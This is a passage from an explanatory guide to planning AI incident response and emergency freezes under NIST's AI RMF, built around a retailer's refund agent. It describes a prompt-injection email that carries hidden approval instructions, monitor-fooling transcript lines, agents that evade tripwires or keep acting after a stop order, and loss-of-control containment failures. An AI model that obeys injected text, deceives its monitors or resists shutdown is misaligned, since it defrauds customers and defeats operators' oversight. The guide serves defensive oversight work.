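To claim that it meets MANAGE 2.4, an organisation needs a mechanism for switching the system off and people who understand that they are responsible for using it. NIST explains "supersede" as bypassing, and applies the provision to a model, some components of a system, or the whole system. The retailer could supersede its agent by sending all customers to clerks, disengage it from the payment software while letting it continue to answer questions, or deactivate it entirely.

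The Core's condition for doing any of this is performance or outcomes "inconsistent with intended use". NIST concedes in the Playbook that such performance doesn't always increase risk. If customers start asking the refund agent about opening hours and it answers correctly, it has departed from its intended use, but nobody needs to switch it off. The Playbook therefore lists five situations in which removal may be necessary:

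1. The system reaches the end of its lifetime.
2. Its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance thresholds.
3. Adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity.
4. The feasible mitigation doesn't meet legal requirements, norms or standards.
5. Monitoring reveals an impending risk, and staff can't find or apply a feasible mitigation in time.

An impending risk is the closest of these to an emergency because it can justify removal before any harm has occurred. If refunds to a few bank accounts are rising every minute and no one can explain why, the retailer can stop the agent on this ground without waiting for a diagnosis. The retailer can use excess risk as a ground only if it has already set a tolerance threshold. Otherwise, its managers will be arguing about how much loss is acceptable while the losses continue.

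The suggested actions for MANAGE 2.4 cover much of what an emergency freeze needs. NIST advises organisations to review their thresholds for bypass or deactivation, plan for backup systems, preserve materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review, and work out the upstream and downstream consequences of stopping a system. For example, when the retailer stops its agent, requests keep arriving at about 400 an hour, and the warehouse may be waiting for a decision before it restocks a returned item.

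In the Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations analyse the root cause of a shutdown, set criteria for redeploying updated components, and decommission and preserve any component they can't bring up to those criteria. These suggestions cover the return to service, which the one-sentence subcategory omits, but each organisation still has to write the criteria.

NIST's strongest wording about stopping is in Part 1 of the framework, which precedes the Core and its list of outcomes. It covers unacceptable negative risk, such as when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. In such cases, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed".

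This is the closest the framework comes to an emergency freeze. It has a trigger, a scope and a condition for ending the stop. The scope includes development, so a laboratory would have to stop working on a dangerous system as well as withdraw it from customers. The words "in a safe manner" allow for the harm that stopping can do, for instance if engineers cut off the refund agent halfway through a payment. But NIST doesn't specify who gives the order, how fast the activity must stop, or who judges whether the risks are "sufficiently managed".

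The passage is also easy to miss because it has no subcategory number. An organisation could work through all 72 subcategories without coming across it, and an audit organised by subcategory would probably miss it too. A planner who wants the framework's authority for a freeze should cite this passage alongside MANAGE 2.4.

The plan shouldn't require stopping the system after every error. In the same part of the document, NIST warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some incidents and failures will happen anyway. If the retailer stopped its agent after each mistaken refund, the agent would hardly ever run.

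### Monitoring, appeals and records

MANAGE 4.1 comes closest in the Core to outlining the whole plan. Its monitoring plan covers incident response, recovery, input from users, appeal and override, decommissioning, and change management. A customer can appeal a refusal by asking for a person to reconsider it, and a clerk can use an override to reverse the agent's decision. These mechanisms fit sensibly in the same plan as incident response because a cluster of successful appeals may mean that the agent is failing in a way its technical monitors don't measure.

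Under MANAGE 4.1, NIST suggests that organisations carry out red teaming on a schedule they set in advance and evaluate whether the exercises work. NIST also suggests sharing errors, near-misses and attack patterns with incident databases, users and other organisations that run similar systems.

MANAGE 4.3 covers what an organisation tells other people and what it records. The people to inform are "relevant AI actors, including affected communities". For the refund agent, these include the customers it wrongly refused, who may not know that anything went wrong. NIST suggests that the account of an error should explain how it was identified, which incidents relate to it, whether the organisation has repaired it, and how the repair can reach everyone affected.

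The organisation keeps two internal databases. One records errors, near-misses, incidents and negative impacts, with the date and number of reports, an assessment of severity and the response. The other records every change to the system, the reason for it, and how staff made, tested and deployed it. If refusals double on a Monday afternoon, responders will want to compare the two to see what changed that day. If a supplier hosts the model, the record of changes will be incomplete unless the supplier announces its updates.

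### What NIST leaves open

An organisation could adopt all of these suggestions and still have no deadline for any step, no named role with the power to stop the system, no numerical threshold and no template for the document. Under MEASURE 2.6, safety metrics reflect response times for failures, so the retailer should measure how long a shutdown takes, but NIST sets no maximum. GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for risk decisions but doesn't specify who acts if an incident happens overnight. The Playbook advises organisations to review their incident thresholds but doesn't propose any.

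There are good reasons for much of this. NIST wrote one framework for organisations of every size and sector. A hospital may need to stop a faulty dosing tool within minutes, while a music service could leave a poor recommendation model running over a weekend. NIST notes that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that people can oversimplify or game a metric. Some sectors already have their own definitions of harm and reporting rules. NIST tells organisations to follow these, and a general deadline might conflict with them. A company of five also can't staff a separate incident team.

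The main objection is that all this discretion goes to the party with a reason to keep the system running. The retailer pays clerks for every hour its agent is off, whereas customers bear part of the loss when a faulty agent stays on. NIST acknowledges that using the framework alone won't provide the appropriate incentives. The point about small firms is also an argument against this discretion, because a firm without specialists is the least able to turn a general outcome into a working procedure.

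Speed is another problem. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If the retailer stopped its refund agent the next morning instead of within ten minutes, the agent would handle thousands more sessions. A plan that doesn't set a time limit for stopping the agent could lead to either result.

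The argument for keeping the framework general is convincing for specific numbers but much weaker for the structure of a plan. NIST couldn't sensibly set the same time limit for hospitals and shops, but it could ask every organisation to write down its own time limit, a threshold and the name of somebody who may stop the system. A form with those three blanks would suit any sector, and a five-person company could fill it in.

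### More specific guidance

NIST publishes profiles that apply the framework in more detail to a particular setting, application or technology. The Generative AI Profile is the relevant one for the refund agent. Its suggested actions include a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable negative risk, which brings the passage from Part 1 into an organisation's procedures. They also include criteria for deactivating a system in line with the organisation's risk tolerance, and a procedure for escalating an incident to its risk management authority once those criteria are met. When the organisation switches a system off, it should tell the people who depend on it why, and what they can use in the meantime.

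With the profile, an organisation plans a halt in advance instead of improvising one. It still has to choose the criteria itself.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is the most detailed federal guidance. It arranges ten practices in five stages. The examples in the table come from *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary in the National Law Review.

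| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational and personnel readiness | Minimal access rights, severity scoring, drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Validation and security of the monitors | Logs that the agent can't alter |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Automatic shutdown of affected runs |
| Recover | 7. Stronger, verified containment before activity resumes | A check that shutdown mechanisms work |
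| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties; 9. Notice to government; 10. Public information | Timelines and transcripts for the victims' responders |

The practices build on SP 800-61r3 and the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and cite the latter's controls throughout, so a security team can connect the practices to procedures it already has. The agencies want organisations to apply them continuously over the life of an incident. Reporting is the last stage in the table, but it may have to begin before the response ends.

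The agencies go well beyond the AI RMF on the decision to start a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. According to the National Law Review, an organisation first carries out a structured risk assessment, which may cover several runs, and goes ahead only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk. GOVERN 2.3 makes leadership responsible in general terms, whereas the agencies make a specific decision depend on leadership's agreement.

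The law firm expects the practices to become the benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. This is a forecast, because the document is expressly not legal or compliance guidance. It is more plausible for the laboratories the agencies had in mind than for other companies. The practices mainly concern highly capable agents on long tasks with "limited human supervision", and CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, as The Vanguard USA reports.

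The retailer's agent does short, narrow tasks and is already in service. The retailer doesn't have the model's weights, so it can't preserve them as the practice on evidence recommends. The advice on recovering from an incident during training doesn't apply either. Other practices apply with little change, including minimal access rights, drills, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and a check of the controls before a restart.

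A deployer also has to monitor identity, meaning the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The security executive who criticised the practices in TechRadar notes that they name four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network) but leave out identity. The criticism is fair for a retailer, because the refund agent can move money only with its credential for the payment software. The practices do recommend limiting access and revoking any credentials that an agent has obtained, but a deployer that monitored only the four named layers would miss its most useful record, which is how the agent uses its credentials.

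The same article recommends keeping an inventory of agents that lists each one's owner, access and underlying model, and giving each agent its own short-lived credential that the company can revoke. The inventory would also extend GOVERN 1.6, which covers AI systems in general. The retailer could use it to find out who is in charge of an agent and what the agent can access, which are two of the first questions in any incident.

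A company also has to find out whether its staff can carry out the plan. In-Q-Tel (2026) offers a tabletop exercise, a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes situation. Almost any organisation can spare an hour. The exercise will show whether people know whom to call and agree on when to stop the system, but it can't show that the shutdown mechanism works, so engineers need to test that separately.

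In-Q-Tel's list of causes can supply the scenarios. The unintentional causes include unauthorised decisions, data drift, discrimination and user error. The intentional ones include backdoors, poisoned training data and model extraction. The retailer might rehearse two cases that involve no attacker, one in which its agent begins to approve claims outside the refund policy and another in which it refuses customers from one region more often than others.

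### A contents page for the refund agent

The retailer's plan could have the following chapters. The last column lists decisions that the AI RMF leaves to the retailer.

| Chapter | Main subcategories | What the retailer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and definitions | GOVERN 4.3 | Which events count as incidents and near-misses |
| 2. Record of the system | GOVERN 1.6 | How much detail to keep on versions, tools and credentials |
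| 3. People and authority | GOVERN 2.1, 2.3 | Who is on call, and who may stop the agent |
| 4. Monitoring and feedback | MEASURE 2.4, 3.1, 3.3 | Which figures to watch, and how often |
| 5. Severity and trigger thresholds | MEASURE 2.6; MANAGE 2.4 | The loss or error rate that calls for a freeze |
| 6. Containment and emergency freeze | MANAGE 2.3, 2.4 | What stops, and within how many minutes |
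| 7. Fallback | MANAGE 2.1, 2.4 | How many cases clerks can take, and which come first |
| 8. Responses to foreseen incidents | MANAGE 1.3 | Which risks deserve their own written steps |
| 9. Evidence and records | MANAGE 2.4, 4.3 | What to keep, for how long, and who may see it |
| 10. The model's supplier | GOVERN 6.2 | What notice and help the contract must guarantee |
| 11. Communication and legal notices | GOVERN 1.1; MANAGE 4.3 | Who writes to customers and authorities, and when |
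| 12. Recovery and release | MANAGE 2.4, 4.1 | What evidence is enough to restart the agent |
| 13. Drills, review and retirement | GOVERN 1.7; MANAGE 4.1 | How often to rehearse, and when to replace the agent |

Some of these decisions conflict, and the retailer should settle the conflicts before an incident. For chapter 9, investigators would like to keep every session in full, but that means keeping customers' names and payment details. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile preserving evidence with their privacy and data minimisation duties before an incident. Chapter 7 sets a practical limit on chapter 6, because a freeze that sends 10,000 sessions a day to a handful of clerks will soon create pressure to lift it, even if nobody has found the fault.

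The retailer needs the supplier's help to write chapter 10. It has to know when the supplier changes the model or finds a fault in it, whom to call at night, and which logs the supplier keeps. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notifications and vendor responsibilities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as an area for future work, so for now the retailer has to negotiate its own terms.

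GOVERN 6.2 gives the retailer only limited support in doing so, because it covers third-party systems "deemed to be high-risk" and the retailer decides which systems those are. Rating the model as low-risk because it only produces text would be a mistake, since the agent turns that text into payments. If a large supplier refuses to negotiate with a single customer, the retailer should assume that the model could change or become unavailable without warning, and choose a fallback that doesn't depend on it.

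## Detection and the threshold for acting

Before the retailer can decide whether to freeze its refund agent, a person or an automated system has to detect a fault. A signal is any measurement that may reveal a fault, such as the total the agent pays out in an hour. An alarm is a notice that a signal has passed a set level and someone should check it. A trigger threshold is the level at which the plan requires a freeze. If the agent normally pays about $10,000 an hour, the retailer might set an alarm at $15,000 and a trigger threshold at $30,000.

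Using the same threshold for alarms and freezes works badly because a low one stops the agent on every busy afternoon, while a high one leaves staff unaware of a fault until it is serious. Microsoft's security team argues that escalating unnecessarily does little harm, while escalating late can do a great deal. That is true of an alarm, which takes a few minutes of somebody's time, but less true of a freeze, which sends about 400 customers an hour to the clerks.

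### What to watch

NIST leaves the choice of signals to each organisation. The table lists six that would suit the refund agent, with invented examples.

| Signal | What raises an alarm | Who watches | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output quality | A sampled decision breaks the refund policy | Refund team | Session log |
| Drift | The share of refusals moves away from its level in testing | Data analyst | Session log |
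| Tool calls | The agent makes two payments for one order | Automatic check, then the engineer on call | Payment software |
| Credentials | The agent's credential opens an unrelated database | Security team | Identity system |
| Network traffic | The agent's software contacts an unfamiliar address | Security team | Network gateway |
| User complaints | Ten customers in an hour report a missing refund | Customer service | Complaints system |

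Analysts need a baseline to recognise drift. For MEASURE 2.4, NIST suggests comparing production figures with the same figures from pre-launch testing, and using statistical tests or human expertise to judge whether inputs or outputs have shifted (reproduced on myctrl.tools). If the agent refused 10% of test cases and now refuses 14% of real ones, an analyst would check whether chance could explain the gap, then whether the change was in the customers or the agent.

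The supplier's updates can also change the agent's decisions. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations monitor pre-trained models independently. The retailer could run the same 200 old cases through the agent every morning, with payments disconnected. A few decisions will vary because a language model can give different answers to the same input, but 30 changed decisions would suggest an unannounced update.

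Complaints usually arrive late, and Microsoft warns that companies without AI-specific signals may first learn of an incident from customers or social media. Complaints are also skewed toward errors that hurt customers, such as a wrongly refused refund, because a customer whom the agent pays twice probably won't write in. They are still useful as a check on the other signals. For MEASURE 3.1, NIST suggests comparing feedback from users and communities with internal measures of performance, according to the Playbook text on myctrl.tools. If complaints double while measured accuracy stays the same, the accuracy measure is probably missing something.

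No standard settles who should do this monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists as open questions who should monitor, how often, and how much people should check automatic monitors. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A company that leaves monitoring to its security team will probably cover only one or two of these, so the plan needs to name who watches each signal and how often.

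### Why ordinary security monitoring misses AI failures

In November 2026 NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, traditional monitoring of networks, endpoints (such as laptops and servers) and identities may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent.

Suppose a fraudster emails the retailer about a real order and includes hidden text telling the agent to approve the claim. The email carries no malware, so the filter lets it through. The agent logs in with its own credential, looks up the order and pays an ordinary amount by the approved route. The session looks normal in the network, server and identity logs. To spot the fraud, someone has to read the message alongside the agent's decision.

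Workshop participants therefore recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", or records of what happens inside an AI system between input and action. For the refund agent, this would include the text it read, the steps it worked through and the tool it chose. The supplier may control some of these records. An agent's written reasoning is also weak evidence of what it did. The security executive in TechRadar advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on the logs of the systems it acted on. The payment software's log is a better record of where the money went than the agent's reasoning, though the reasoning may help explain why the agent sent it there.

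AI faults can also be hard to reproduce, a difficulty IR 8621 covers. In conventional software, the same input usually produces the same fault, but an AI system may produce a different output the second time. Failing to reproduce Tuesday's bad refund on Wednesday therefore doesn't show that the agent was working properly. The log has to contain enough to reconstruct the session without repeating it, including the message, the order data, the model version and every tool call with its time.

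These findings come from presentations and discussions among workshop participants, so they don't measure how many incidents conventional monitoring misses. They agree with other evidence, though. The Technology Policy Institute, in its summary of filings to NIST, reports that Partnership on AI, the software company Splunk and the research centre CSET all called standards for logging and observing AI systems underdeveloped. Of the three, only Splunk, which sells monitoring software, has an interest in saying so.

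Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation may also resort to an excessive system-wide suspension if it can't determine the scope of an incident. If the retailer can't tell which sessions read the fraudster's emails, it may have to stop all of them.

### The October 2026 practices on detection

Two of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA concern detection. The agencies start with a definition of each agent's intended security boundary and scope of action, according to the National Law Review. The refund agent's scope might be to look up orders, message the customer who opened the session, and pay refunds of up to $2,000 to the card used for the order. Once the scope is written down, a monitor can flag a payment to a different card without judging whether it was fraudulent.

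Operators then monitor the agent's trajectory (its sequence of steps), reasoning and outputs, using programmed checks and real-time monitors. The list of layers to monitor does not include identity, but ExecutiveGov reports that the document refers readers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens.

The agencies also advise operators to ensure that agents cannot reach the monitoring processes or logs, and to attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. They recommend treating the monitored output as something that may contain an exploit aimed at the monitor. If the monitor is a language model that reads transcripts, a line such as "a supervisor has already checked this refund" could cause it to let a bad payment through.

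Another recommendation is to plant "canaries", bait that no legitimate task would touch. The retailer could create a fake customer record and a password that opens nothing, and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses either. CISA has published a guide to such decoys for critical infrastructure, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Cyber Decoy Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* reports that they tend to produce alerts defenders can trust, probably because staff and software have no ordinary reason to touch them. Canaries catch only agents or intruders that touch them, so they would miss the refund agent if it overpaid real customers through the normal payment route.

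### Logs and broken monitors

The AI RMF does not specify how long to keep logs, but CISA's Logging Reference Architecture of August 2026 offers a benchmark. It is meant for federal civilian agencies, though CISA also encourages critical infrastructure operators and other government bodies to use it. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) gives the federal baseline as six months of directly searchable logs and one year of retrievable logs.

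That is much longer than the 90 days the TechRadar article gives as typical. The article cites a laboratory that notified a victim 84 days after a breach, which would leave a company that keeps logs for 90 days only six days to save its evidence. A year seems a sensible minimum for the refund agent's payment and credential logs, which are small, but full conversations take more space and contain personal data.

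MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop also raised this conflict between evidence and privacy. The retailer could compromise by removing card numbers from the session log, restricting access to the rest, and suspending deletion as soon as an alarm proves real. NIST may revise SP 800-92, its guide to log management, to cover AI.

A collected log isn't always usable. CISA warns that the data may arrive too late, lack important details, carry unreliable timestamps, or survive only as a summary. An entry that reads "refund approved" is of little use without the message that led to the approval. Summaries written by an AI tool can't replace the missing records, because CISA treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events.

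A broken monitor raises no alarms, so staff can mistake its failure for normal operation. Each monitor should therefore send a regular message confirming that it is running, and staff should feed it a few known faults every day to check that it raises alarms. According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. The retailer could decide that if its payment monitor sends no message for five minutes, the agent stops paying refunds but continues to answer questions. Evidence of tampering would justify stopping the agent completely, because tampering, unlike an outage, is usually deliberate.

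### A hundred false alarms a day

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose one refund session in 10,000 has a fault, and the detector catches 95% of faulty sessions but wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. The table shows an average day.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| No fault | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |
| Total | 100.94 | 9,899.06 | 10,000 |

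The detector raises about 101 alarms a day, of which about one is real. The probability that a given alarm is real is 0.95 divided by 100.94, or 0.94%. The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of a fault from 0.01% to almost 1%.

If a clerk needs five minutes to review each alarm, the day's alarms take more than eight hours, so the retailer employs a person full time to find one faulty session. That person will also get used to alarms being false. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* describes how CISA saw this effect when its testers broke into two organisations. The first organisation's security team lost the real alerts among false and trivial ones, and closed one of them because nobody could work out who owned the affected server. The second had tuned its alerts to normal activity, and contained the threat within 20 minutes. Two organisations are a small sample, but they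 faced similar attacks and had similar alerts.

Reducing false alarms helps far more here than catching the last few faults. Catching every fault would raise the probability that an alarm is real from 0.94% to only 0.99%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that probability to 8.7% and leave the clerk with about 11 alarms a day.

### When a freeze is worth its cost

A low probability doesn't by itself make an alarm safe to ignore. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, L the harm that a freeze would avert if it is, and C the cost of the freeze. Without a freeze, the expected loss is p times L. With a freeze, the retailer pays C whether or not there was a fault. Freezing is therefore the cheaper choice when:

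p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

L includes only the harm that a freeze can still prevent. If the agent has already sent the money, freezing the session prevents very little harm, so the detector has to run before the agent sends the payment.

For a single session, suppose L is $2,000 and C is $5, the cost of having a clerk finish the case. The expected harm is 0.94% of $2,000, or about $19, so freezing the session pays. Over a day, the retailer spends about $505 to freeze 101 sessions and averts $1,900 of harm on average. It can therefore freeze sessions automatically even though nearly every freeze is unnecessary.

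Suppose a fault across all sessions would cause $500,000 of harm that freezing the whole agent could avert, and the freeze would cost $40,000 in extra staff and delayed refunds. The retailer should then freeze only if p, the probability of such a fault, is above 8%. A single alarm has less than a 1% chance of being real, so it does not justify a freeze on its own. Most people would still consider 8% a low threshold. At that probability, 25 freezes cost $1 million, and the two that prove necessary avert $1 million of harm, so a manager who expects most freezes to be justified in hindsight will freeze too late.

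Counting alarms is one way to decide whether to stop the whole agent. If sessions arrive evenly through the day, the detector raises about four false alarms an hour. Chance alone would produce 15 or more in an hour about once in four years. A bad update that spoiled one session in 20 would add about 20 alarms an hour. If the retailer expects one such update a year, a real fault will be present in about four in five of the hours with at least 15 alarms, so p is around 80% and the agent should stop.

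Lowering the trigger threshold to 12 alarms would catch smaller faults, but about 11 hours a year would reach that threshold by chance. With one real fault a year, p would be just above 8%, and the freezes would barely be worthwhile. A retailer can use this calculation to replace a vague instruction to stop the agent when "alarms are unusually high" with a specific number.

### Where the rule becomes unreliable

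The rule works only if the retailer can estimate its inputs. If the harm from a fault across the whole agent could be anything from $50,000 to $5 million, the threshold ranges from 80% to 0.8%. Managers who disagree about whether to stop the agent can each choose an estimate of harm that supports their position, and the formula can't resolve their disagreement.

This problem is worse when the potential harm is catastrophic. If L is $10 billion and C is still $40,000, a freeze is worth its cost at any probability of harm above 0.0004%, so almost any alarm would justify one. Nobody can reliably distinguish a probability of 0.0004% from one ten times smaller, especially for an event that has never happened. NIST's *Measure* function calls for organisations to document the risks they can't measure, but this doesn't give them a threshold.

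The lack of agreed thresholds is clearest for the most serious failures. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examine cases in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Waiting for more evidence may therefore raise p but reduce L, the harm a freeze can still avert.

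Correlated alarms make p look higher than it is. If the retailer adds a second, equally accurate detector whose errors are independent of the first's, alarms from both on the same session raise p from 0.94% to about 47%. If the second detector makes the same mistakes as the first, p stays at 0.94%. With two language models from the same developer, p would probably be somewhere in between. The agencies recommend using models from outside the original model's family to check facts after an incident, and the same precaution makes sense for alarms.

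False alarms can also cluster because of an outside event. After a holiday sale, hundreds of customers may return discounted bundles that the detector has rarely seen, and the retailer could reach 15 alarms in an hour even though nothing is wrong. The retailer should test its thresholds on past sales before relying on them.

Slow harm to a group may produce no alarms. Suppose customers in one region make 500 refund requests a day, and an update raises the agent's refusal rate there from 10% to 12%, or from about 50 refusals a day to 60. Each refusal may look defensible, and ordinary variation could easily produce 60 on a single day. Over a week, however, the agent refuses about 420 requests instead of the expected 350, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. A weekly comparison by region can find this fault, which a detector that examines one session at a time would miss.

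The retailer may also undervalue this harm, since the refused customers bear most of it. If L includes only the retailer's own losses, following the rule will mean leaving the agent on when counting everyone's losses fairly would justify stopping it.

### Fixed tripwires

An alternative is a fixed tripwire, an event that triggers a freeze without anyone estimating p or L at the time. For the refund agent, the events could be any use of a canary password, any payment to a card other than the one used for the order, or any change to the agent's own logs. For slow harm, the tripwire could be a refusal rate in one region that stays outside its normal range for a week.

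The main argument for tripwires is that the organisation makes the hard judgement before an incident, without the pressure of mounting losses. Tripwires also work quickly, which matters because, as Microsoft points out, a gap in a safety filter can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first one. They are most useful where the formula is weakest, because an organisation doesn't need to estimate the possible damage to decide that an agent must never alter its own logs.

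Tripwires cover only events that somebody anticipated, and an agent or attacker that knows where they are may avoid them. An attacker could also trigger one deliberately to shut down the retailer's refunds during a sale. A tripwire that froze the whole agent by mistake once a month would cost $480,000 a year, almost as much as the $500,000 incident it was meant to prevent. Staff would probably disable it long before the year ended.

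For the retailer, this favours setting a few tripwires on events that almost never happen in normal work and using the counting rule for everything else. The case for tripwires is stronger at a laboratory training a highly capable agent, because the possible harm is larger and harder to estimate. A false stop there mostly wastes research time and computing, since no customers are waiting for the agent's answers.

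## Emergency freezes: what is stopped and what is kept

When a signal passes its trigger threshold, the retailer has to stop something. Passing one session to a clerk costs about $5, while stopping the whole refund agent costs about $40,000, so a plan that only tells staff to "stop the agent" is too vague. An emergency freeze has four parts. The trigger is the measured level or event that starts it. The scope is the activity that stops. The preserved state is whatever must survive the stop, such as logs, unfinished work and the system's configuration. The release condition is what somebody must show before the activity resumes.

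A freeze for the refund agent could make the payment software reject all the agent's requests if payments pass $30,000 in an hour. Open sessions, logs and pending refunds would stay as they are. Payments would resume once an engineer had explained the rise and a clerk had found no bad refunds in a sample of the pending ones.

If the retailer doesn't specify the scope of the freeze, the engineer on call has to guess it during the incident. If it doesn't preserve the system's state, it may stop the losses but be unable to find out what caused them or which customers it still owes money. If it sets no release condition, the freeze will probably end when too many customers complain.

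### Freezes and other ways to intervene

MANAGE 2.4 names three ways to take a system out of operation, and any of them can implement a freeze. Engineers can also respond to a fault in other ways, some of which resemble a freeze but serve a different purpose.

| Action | What happens | How it relates to a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Supersede | A person or another system does the work instead | Can carry out a freeze and supply the fallback |
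| Disengage | The AI system runs but loses its connection to a tool or process | Can carry out a narrow freeze |
| Deactivate | The system, or a component, stops running | Can carry out a wide freeze |
| Decommission | The system leaves service, temporarily or for good | A permanent removal has no release condition |
| Rollback | Engineers restore an earlier version | Changes the system, and may destroy evidence |
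| Patch | Engineers alter the component they think is faulty | Needs a probable cause |
| Policy pause | Managers suspend an activity for a general reason, such as expected new rules | Needs no incident, and may let current work finish |

A retailer might deactivate its agent on Monday and switch it back on at noon because the phones are busy. This uses a mechanism in MANAGE 2.4, but it isn't a freeze, because nobody set a condition for the restart.

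A freeze should normally come before a rollback or patch because it doesn't depend on knowing what caused the incident. A rollback or patch can end the incident while keeping the service running, but only if the engineers have correctly identified the cause.

The five situations in which NIST says removal may be necessary differ in urgency. A system at the end of its lifetime needs decommissioning, usually with months of notice. Excess risk and impending risk both call for a freeze. If the organisation cannot mitigate a risk itself, it can freeze the system while it looks for outside help and retire it if none is available. If the only feasible mitigation breaks a legal requirement, the organisation has to remove at least the affected function, and the urgency depends on whether the system is still causing the problem.

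### Scopes from one session to training

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams described graded restrictions that a developer could impose on discovering that a model already in use was dangerous. The developer could restrict particular users, limit how often users query the model, remove features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper recommended that developers keep control over access to their models and establish in advance, with the companies that build on those models, that developers may take these steps. Its framework covers models that people access through an interface. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't enforce most of these restrictions.

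Agents need options besides rate limits, which help against a user who asks a thousand harmful questions but much less against an agent that can do serious damage with one payment. Freezing the agent's permission to use a particular tool is often better.

| Scope | What stops | What keeps running | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | A single conversation or run | All other sessions, including any with the same fault | A person finishes one case |
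| One tool or permission | One kind of action, such as payments | Conversations and the other tools | People do that step by hand, and some tasks stall halfway |
| One user group | Service to a region, customer or type of account | Service to everybody else | Innocent users in the group lose service |
| One model version | Every use of that version | Other versions | The replacement may lack recent fixes and needs testing |
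| The whole service | All sessions and actions | Systems that don't depend on the service | The fallback takes the full load, and dependent services may fail |
| Training itself | Further changes to the model's weights | Copies of the model already in use | Idle computers and lost research time |

Session freezes are cheap and work well for isolated faults, but the retailer needs a wider scope as soon as the faults have a common source. Suppose a bad update spoils one refund session in 20, or 500 a day, and the detector from the previous section catches 95% of them. Freezing the flagged sessions would still miss 25 bad ones a day. At $2,000 each, those would cost $50,000 a day, which is more than the $40,000 cost of freezing the whole agent.

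If the retailer freezes the system for customers from one region or of one nationality, it may be treating them unequally because of a fault in its own software. It should send those customers to clerks instead of turning them away.

Stopping training prevents further changes to the model's weights, but an agent active in a training environment can continue to act unless the laboratory halts that run too. Copies of the model that customers already use are unaffected. The laboratory therefore has to decide separately whether to stop the training process, the agents running in it, and any deployed copies.

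### Why isolating one machine may not be enough

In an ordinary break-in, responders often disconnect the infected computer from the network. If the retailer does this with the server that runs its agent's software, the agent's credential for the payment software still works from any other machine that has a copy. A payment job that the agent scheduled an hour earlier may still run, and a second agent to which it delegated a task may keep running too.

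Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop raised this problem, and ExecutiveGov reports that the agency's account of the workshop lists "authorization-scoped containment" as an area that needs more attention. In this kind of containment, responders revoke the agent's permissions, wherever it is running. For the refund agent, they would revoke its credential at the payment software instead of unplugging a cable.

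Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how human attackers from abroad stole a commercial signing key and used it to forge access tokens, the digital passes that let software into an account. They took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. Disconnecting a single computer wouldn't have invalidated the forged tokens.

A company can revoke only the access it knows about. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends cataloguing every non-human identity connected to an AI system. The catalogue includes the system's roles, keys and service accounts, the trust between services, and any tokens that pass authority from one service to another. A responder can then cut off all of an agent's access at once instead of discovering a forgotten key later.

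How a company issues credentials also determines how narrow its freezes can be. If the refund agent shares a credential with the loyalty programme, revoking it stops both. Some software doesn't check whether a token has been cancelled and accepts it until it expires. With 12-hour tokens, the agent might keep making payments all afternoon after its account was closed, whereas with 15-minute tokens it could handle about 100 more sessions at most. Revocation may also require the cloud provider's cooperation, according to Help Net Security, so the retailer should settle who does what before an incident.

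Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that even a convincing order to stop is worth little if the agent can still use its tools, so a freeze has to remove the agent's access too. The article proposes a stand-down drill, in which the organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are no longer doing anything. The drill would cover agents that work together as well as single ones. The article also advises organisations to give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will obey. Nobody can really be sure of that, since obedience in a drill doesn't guarantee obedience in an incident. Removing permissions works whether the agent obeys or not, and the drill is most valuable for testing that the organisation can remove them.

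### Short-term containment and the first hour

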